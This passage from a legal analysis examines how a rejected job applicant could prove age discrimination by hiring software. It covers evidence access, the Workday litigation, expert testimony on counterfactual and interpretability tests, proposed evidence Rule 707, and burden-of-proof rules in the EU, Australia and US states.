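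An expert can also compare applicants just above and just below the software's cutoff, whose résumés should be nearly equal in quality. If the recruiter interviewed most applicants who scored 50 or 51 and hardly any who scored 48 or 49, the cutoff probably influenced the recruiter, whatever the written reasons were.

### Two managers

Two hiring managers at the warehouse company each handle 100 applications. The software recommends interviewing the 40 people who score 50 or more and rejecting the other 60. The first manager follows 98 of the recommendations, usually within a minute, working from a screen that shows the score and a short summary. The second reads the original résumés, follows 70 recommendations and writes down a reason for every decision. The second manager's 30 departures could be distributed among the 100 applications in very different ways.

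| | First manager, follows 98 | Second manager, follows 70, stricter than the software | Second manager, follows 70, more lenient than the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewed, of the 40 recommended | 39 | 14 | 34 |
| Rejected, of the 60 not recommended | 59 | 56 | 36 |

The applicant scored 41, and an expert shows that she would have scored 55 with a later graduation year. The personnel director had turned on the graduation-year factor to keep out older applicants, so the score reflects the director's bias.

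If the first manager rejected her, she has a strong case. People the software recommended almost always got an interview, so she very probably would have got one if not for her age. The 98% rate alone would not prove this, but this manager had little besides the score to go on. Justice Alito would call the manager's decision a rubber stamp, and the majority's rule would produce the same result. The company could still argue that her lack of night-shift experience was reason enough to reject her, but it would have no record that anyone had considered that.

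If the stricter version of the second manager rejected her, her age claim is weak. That manager interviewed only 14 of the 40 people the software recommended, or 35%, so she would probably have been rejected even with a score of 55. Her own chances were probably lower than 35%, because recommended applicants are likely to be better qualified on average. The company's position would be stronger if the manager had noted at the time that she had never run a night shift, and had applied the same standard to everyone. However, the manager also rejected 56 of the 60 people with low scores. If she were suing over race or sex under Title VII, and a software setting had penalised that trait, she could argue that the score played some part in her rejection. The company would then have to prove that the manager would have rejected her anyway.

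She is in a better position with the more lenient manager, who followed just as many recommendations. That manager interviewed 34 of the 40 people the software recommended (85%) and rejected 60% of the people it did not recommend. A score of 55 would probably have gotten her an interview, unless the written reason in her file shows otherwise. A company that advertises a 30% override rate as proof of human judgment should therefore expect to be asked which recommendations its managers overrode.

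The result changes if nobody switched the factor on and the software learned it from old hiring decisions. The first manager's near-total agreement would still be equally good evidence of causation, but *Staub* requires a person who acted out of bias, and no such person can be identified.

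## Getting the evidence and carrying the burden of proof

The applicant has only a rejection email. The employer has the log of how often its warehouse recruiter followed the software, the vendor has the model that produced the score of 41, and either company may have run tests that it never published.

### What a complaint must contain

A defendant usually starts by asking the judge to dismiss the case before discovery has produced many documents. The governing decision, *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), was about motive. The authorities had detained Javaid Iqbal, a Pakistani Muslim, in New York after the September 11, 2001 attacks. He alleged that the attorney general and the director of the FBI had approved harsh conditions for men like him because of their religion and national origin. The Supreme Court, repeating the distinction it had drawn in ruling against Helen Feeney, found that Iqbal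 had not alleged facts that made this purpose plausible, so he could not use discovery to look for them.

The Court held in *Swierkiewicz v. Sorema* (2002) that workers do not have to plead every step of *McDonnell Douglas*. Someone dismissed by a hostile manager can often write a good complaint from memory, because she knows what the manager said and who replaced her. The warehouse applicant never met anyone and doesn't know who else applied, and Derek Mobley had the same difficulty with his intentional discrimination claims.

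A rejected applicant could apply again with a later graduation year, as the iTutorGroup applicant did with a later date of birth. But a false date on a job application gives the employer a lawful reason to reject her. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), an age discrimination case, a secretary had copied confidential papers to protect herself before she was fired. The Supreme Court let her sue but limited what she could recover, because the newspaper would have fired her for the copying once it found out.

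A safer method is to add a disparate impact claim. If that claim survives, discovery on it may produce evidence of intent, as discovery in Mobley still could.

### Arbitration

Many workers have given up the right to go to court by signing arbitration agreements. In *Circuit City v. Adams* (2001), the Supreme Court enforced an arbitration clause in a job application, and *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018) let employers require workers to arbitrate their claims individually. Alexander Colvin, of Cornell University, estimated from a 2017 survey that about 56% of non-union private-sector employees were bound by such agreements.

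Individual arbitration is bad for statistical claims, which need thousands of other applicants' results. It is less of a problem for a counterfactual test, which needs only the claimant's own application and the model. Arbitrators can also admit evidence without applying the federal rules on experts. But the vendor has usually signed no agreement with the worker, and several federal appeals courts have held that arbitrators can't make an outsider hand over documents before the hearing. A warehouse manager would also have to pay an expert to run the test, and the next rejected applicant would have to pay for it again because awards are usually confidential.

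### Two companies, each pointing to the other

The vendor and the employer each hold part of the evidence, which can lead to disputes over producing it, as in *Mobley*. When the plaintiffs asked Workday for data on who had applied to certain companies, Workday answered that it did not own the data and that handing it over might break privacy laws. In May 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ordered both sides to file arguments on the issue. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler decided the dispute on May 29, 2026.

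She ruled for Workday. A party to a federal lawsuit must produce what is in its possession, custody or control, and she took control to mean a legal right to get the data on demand. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday's contracts let it disclose customers' data if a court ordered it to, and that the plaintiffs thought this amounted to control. But customers could go to court to block a disclosure, as Favro points out in *AI Governance*, so Workday could not get the data on demand.

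Some customers had already told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. Judge Beeler noticed this and urged everyone to cooperate, since the plaintiffs would otherwise have to subpoena hundreds of employers. Six months later Workday used the gap in the plaintiffs' data in its own favour. According to Bot Mutiny, it told the court that the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age because the data contained no ages.

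The ruling can reasonably be defended because the employers made the hiring decisions and have the fullest records, and because the applicants' own privacy is at stake. But Favro advises other companies to write similar contracts, and if they do, two businesses will be able to decide between themselves how hard it is for a third person to sue either of them.

### Tests that lawyers ordered

The plaintiffs also asked for the results of Workday's own bias tests. Judge Beeler held that attorney-client privilege protected the results, because lawyers had chosen the data, the purpose was legal advice, and only people who needed the results for that advice could see them. Workday had mentioned its testing in a public fact sheet, but she did not think this waived the privilege.

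Privilege ordinarily covers what a client and a lawyer tell each other and leaves the underlying facts open to discovery. Beeler treated the test data differently because the lawyers' selection of it could reveal their thinking. She thought the data had some value as evidence of disparate impact but was not the best evidence.

Workday's bias testing could be the best evidence of motive, because it might show whether Workday knew that its tools responded to race itself. Beeler ordered Workday to produce its workforce reports to the federal government, because it uses its own tools to hire and the reports bear on what it knew about demographic disparities. The plaintiffs can therefore look for evidence that Workday knew of unequal results, but Workday's lawyers can withhold any test of what caused them. Maatman and colleagues recommend that companies conduct their bias testing under the direction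 of legal counsel for this reason.

A company that cites favorable test results in its defense will generally have to disclose the tests, even if they would otherwise be privileged. The privilege also does not cover ordinary use of a chatbot. Favro contrasts *Mobley* with *United States v. Heppner*, where a court refused to protect 31 documents that a defendant had generated with Claude. A personnel director who asks a chatbot how to get a younger workforce usually could not protect the conversation by sending it to a lawyer afterwards.

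### Trade secrets

Vendors often claim that their models are trade secrets. In American civil cases this seldom blocks disclosure entirely, because a judge can order the vendor to disclose the model only to the other side's lawyers and expert. Secrecy claims have been more effective when people challenge a public body that relied on a private company's product.

A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a risk score from a program whose maker would not reveal how it weighed his answers. Loomis objected to the use of the score, but the state's supreme court upheld the sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The judge had said the sentence would have been the same without the score, which is a same-decision defence, and Loomis had no way to test that claim. In 2017, a federal judge let Houston teachers take a due process claim to trial because their school district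 rated them with secret software and they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right. The district then settled.

### What a judge asks of an expert

Even if the applicant gets the model and her expert tests it, the judge still decides whether a jury may hear the result. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, whoever offers an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on enough facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993) listed factors a judge may consider: whether the method can be tested, whether other researchers have reviewed it, its error rate, the standards that control its use, and how widely the field accepts it. *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) added that a judge may exclude an opinion if there is "too great an analytical gap" between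 it and the data.

The first step is a counterfactual test. An expert reruns 200 other applications from the company's log, and 197 return the logged score, so the model being tested is almost certainly the one the company used. The expert then changes the applicant's graduation year, and her score rises from 41 to 55. Next, the expert makes 400 edits that should make no difference, such as reordering the hobbies on other people's résumés. In 4 of them the score moves by 14 points or more, so the false-alarm rate for a change of that size is about 1%.

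A judge should admit this evidence. Researchers have used matched applications for decades, and although Kohler-Hausmann and others dispute what a changed result means, nobody disputes that the score changed. The vendor's expert can repeat the test in an afternoon. The parties can still argue about whether the year was a proxy for age or for out-of-date training, and a jury can decide that.

An interpretability finding is harder to get admitted. In the earlier example, the model rejected the applicant in 38 of 100 runs, and in 15 of 100 after the expert neutralised age inside it. The expert could repeat this ablation with 50 directions unrelated to age. If three of them also cut rejections to 15 or fewer, the false-alarm rate would be 6%. That would be a real error rate, but only for this model and this résumé, and the published work on hiring models concerned race and sex, not age. Given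 the weights, the vendor's expert could reproduce the calculation exactly, but could also choose other defensible settings and get a different answer, as Mahale did with circuits in GPT-2. A careful judge might admit the ablation if the edited résumé supported the same conclusion, and exclude it if it stood alone.

A probe showing that the model represented the applicant as an older worker should fail under *Joiner* if the expert offers it to prove what changed the score.

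No expert of either kind should testify about what the vendor wanted, because jurors can read the emails for themselves. In the *Rezulin* litigation over a diabetes drug (2004), a federal judge in New York excluded expert opinions on a company's motives because no field of expertise covers them.

### The proposed rule on machine evidence

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so it is unclear what happens when someone offers a program's output without an expert to explain it. The committee of judges and lawyers that drafts the federal evidence rules proposed Rule 707 to fill this gap. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department opposed, and accepted comments until February 16, 2026.

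On May 7, 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided not to go ahead yet with its proposed rule on AI output. Its report (2026) describes mixed comments. Some commenters thought there was no problem to solve, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association thought courts were already seeing AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The committee's redrafted rule would hold AI output to the Rule 702 standards and require notice to the other side. It would ordinarily require an expert to show that the system works, but in exceptional cases would accept other proof, such as validation studies with a low error rate.

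Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is not in force, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The advisory committee planned an October symposium on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

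If a version were adopted, its effect on the 41 would depend on what the score was offered to prove. When the applicant offers it to show what the recruiter saw, its accuracy doesn't matter. If the company offers it to prove that she was a weak candidate, the score serves as expert evidence of her abilities, and the company would have to show that the program measures them reliably. Under the draft note, judges would ask whether the training data represent the population in the case, what records the system keeps, and whether anyone can reproduce the output. The output of many hiring tools would be hard to reproduce. An applicant who pasted her rejection into a chatbot and offered its output as evidence that the employer was biased would fail for the same reasons.

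### Rules that move the burden

European Union equality law requires less of the claimant. She must establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the employer must then prove that there was none. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish company paid individual supplements under a system so opaque that women could not tell why they earned less. The Court of Justice held that, because the system was opaque, the employer had to justify it once the women showed that their average pay was lower than men's across a fairly large group.

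A German software company twice rejected Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer, without interviewing her or giving a reason. In 2012 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that she had no right to know whom the company had hired, but that a national court could consider the company's refusal to tell her when deciding whether to presume discrimination.

Data protection law may now give someone like Meister more information. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22, 2025), an Austrian phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the check had used the customer's data, and that a formula would not be enough. It might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. In that case, the defendant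 would run a counterfactual test and send the result to the claimant. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to a court or regulator, which then decides what the customer may see.

This right applies only to automated decisions. The Court held in *SCHUFA* (2023) that a score counts as an automated decision if the company receiving it draws strongly on it. A score would probably qualify if the manager follows 98 recommendations in 100, but probably not if the manager follows 70 after reading every résumé. If the warehouse were in Germany and the manager who follows 98 had rejected her, the applicant could ask for an explanation, learn that a later graduation year would have raised her score, and use that to shift the burden of proof. The company could still try to justify the difference in treatment, which EU law allows for age.

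Under Australia's Fair Work Act 2009, if a worker alleges that an employer acted for a forbidden reason, the court presumes it did unless the employer proves otherwise. The forbidden reason need only be one of the employer's reasons, and High Court judges have described the test as whether it was a "substantial and operative" one. An employer does not avoid liability by showing that its other reasons would have led it to the same decision.

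The burden of proof can decide a case. When Qantas outsourced its ground-handling work in 2020, it failed to convince the trial judge that heading off future strikes was not part of the responsible executive's motive. The workers won without the judge having to find that it was, and the High Court upheld the result in 2023. But an employer can discharge the burden with a believable witness. In *Barclay* (2012), a college suspended a union official over an email alleging that staff had been asked to fake documents. The chief executive testified that the reason was how the official had raised the matter, not the union role. The trial judge believed this testimony, and the High Court accepted it as enough.

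An honest warehouse recruiter could give the same kind of evidence about age. The presumption means that the applicant does not have to prove a human motive, but the employer can rebut it by showing that no human had one. If no person took part in the rejection, the employer has no decision-maker to call as a witness. The Act's drafters had no occasion to consider whether the employer would then lose for lack of proof or win because software has no reasons.

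American credit law requires lenders to explain refusals without shifting the burden of proof. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. The regulation says that failing to reach a qualifying score is not a sufficient reason. The official commentary suggests identifying the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed. It also requires the lender to name the factor it actually relied on, even if that factor's connection with creditworthiness is unclear. A lender whose scoring system used year of graduation might therefore have to list it as a reason.

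Job applicants have no general equivalent. In January 2026 two of them sued Eightfold, a hiring software company, arguing that its scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. If they are right, employers would have to show applicants the report before rejecting them because of it.

### Less enforcement of unequal effects

An executive order of April 23, 2025 told federal agencies to stop prioritising disparate impact enforcement and to work towards removing disparate impact liability where they could. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then moved to close pending charges based only on disparate impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its rules against unjustified disparate impact in programmes it funds. Private plaintiffs had been unable to enforce those rules in court since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), so only claims of intentional discrimination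 remain for those programmes.

An executive order can't repeal the disparate impact provision that Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991, so Mobley and others can still sue under it. But they lose the help of an agency that could investigate, compel records and pay for experts. People without a lawyer willing to finance a statistical case are left with an intentional claim, which they must plead with facts about somebody's purpose. The change also affects who sues, because federal agencies are still pursuing intentional discrimination, including against white people and men. Several audits of language models found preferences for women or Black applicants, so a man with a good counterfactual test may get more help from the government than the warehouse applicant would.

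States have moved in different directions.

| Law | In force since | Effect on proof |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | 2023 | Requires a yearly independent bias audit of hiring tools, covering race and sex but not age |
| California employment regulations | October 2025 | Anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant evidence for either side |
| Illinois, amended Human Rights Act | January 2026 | Forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or ZIP codes as a proxy |
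| Texas, Responsible AI Governance Act | January 2026 | Requires intent, and an unequal effect alone does not prove it; only the attorney general can sue |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | October 2026 | An employer cannot use AI as a defence to a discrimination claim |

The Connecticut entry is based on *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), which calls the state's rule on employer liability the strictest in the country. The rule prevents employers from defending a decision on the ground that an automated tool made it. It may not help a plaintiff who must prove motive, because an employer could say that arguing nobody intended anything denies an element of the claim and isn't a defence. The California rule is in some tension with Judge Beeler's order. An employer must disclose its tests to get credit for them, and if it keeps them privileged, others may question whether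 it did any.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that requires makers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care. In 2025, under pressure to rewrite the law, the state postponed it to June 30, 2026, so a lawyer should check whether the original text has changed before relying on it. A December 2025 executive order singled out Colorado's law for criticism and set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI rules in court.

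### Who should carry the burden

One argument for leaving the burden on plaintiffs is that so many job applicants are rejected that even a low error rate would produce many unfounded claims. If a counterfactual test has a false-alarm rate of 1%, running it on a million rejected people whom the software treated fairly would still give about 10,000 of them an apparent case. If each could make the employer prove that it did not discriminate, many employers would pay to settle meritless claims. Deliberate discrimination is also a serious accusation, and it is hard to prove that a reason played no part in a decision. An employer that rents its software may be as unable as the applicant to explain a particular score. Justice O'Connor also warned in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank* (1988) that employers under too much pressure to justify their figures may adopt quotas, which would be another kind of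 intentional discrimination.

The *Price Waterhouse* plurality shifted the burden of proof to the employer because a wrongdoer should bear the risk of uncertainty. That reasoning does not justify shifting it to every employer with a rejected applicant. Unequal access to the evidence is a better reason. The vendor can rerun an application with one fact changed at almost no cost, but the applicant first needs a complaint that survives a motion to dismiss, a court that will hear the case, a discovery order against the right company and an expert. By then, the model may no longer exist.

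The two positions differ more on motive than on what the software did. A court could require an employer to produce the rerun, and rule against it on what the software did if it had not kept the model. The applicant would still have to show that somebody wanted the result. This arrangement would do little harm to an innocent employer.
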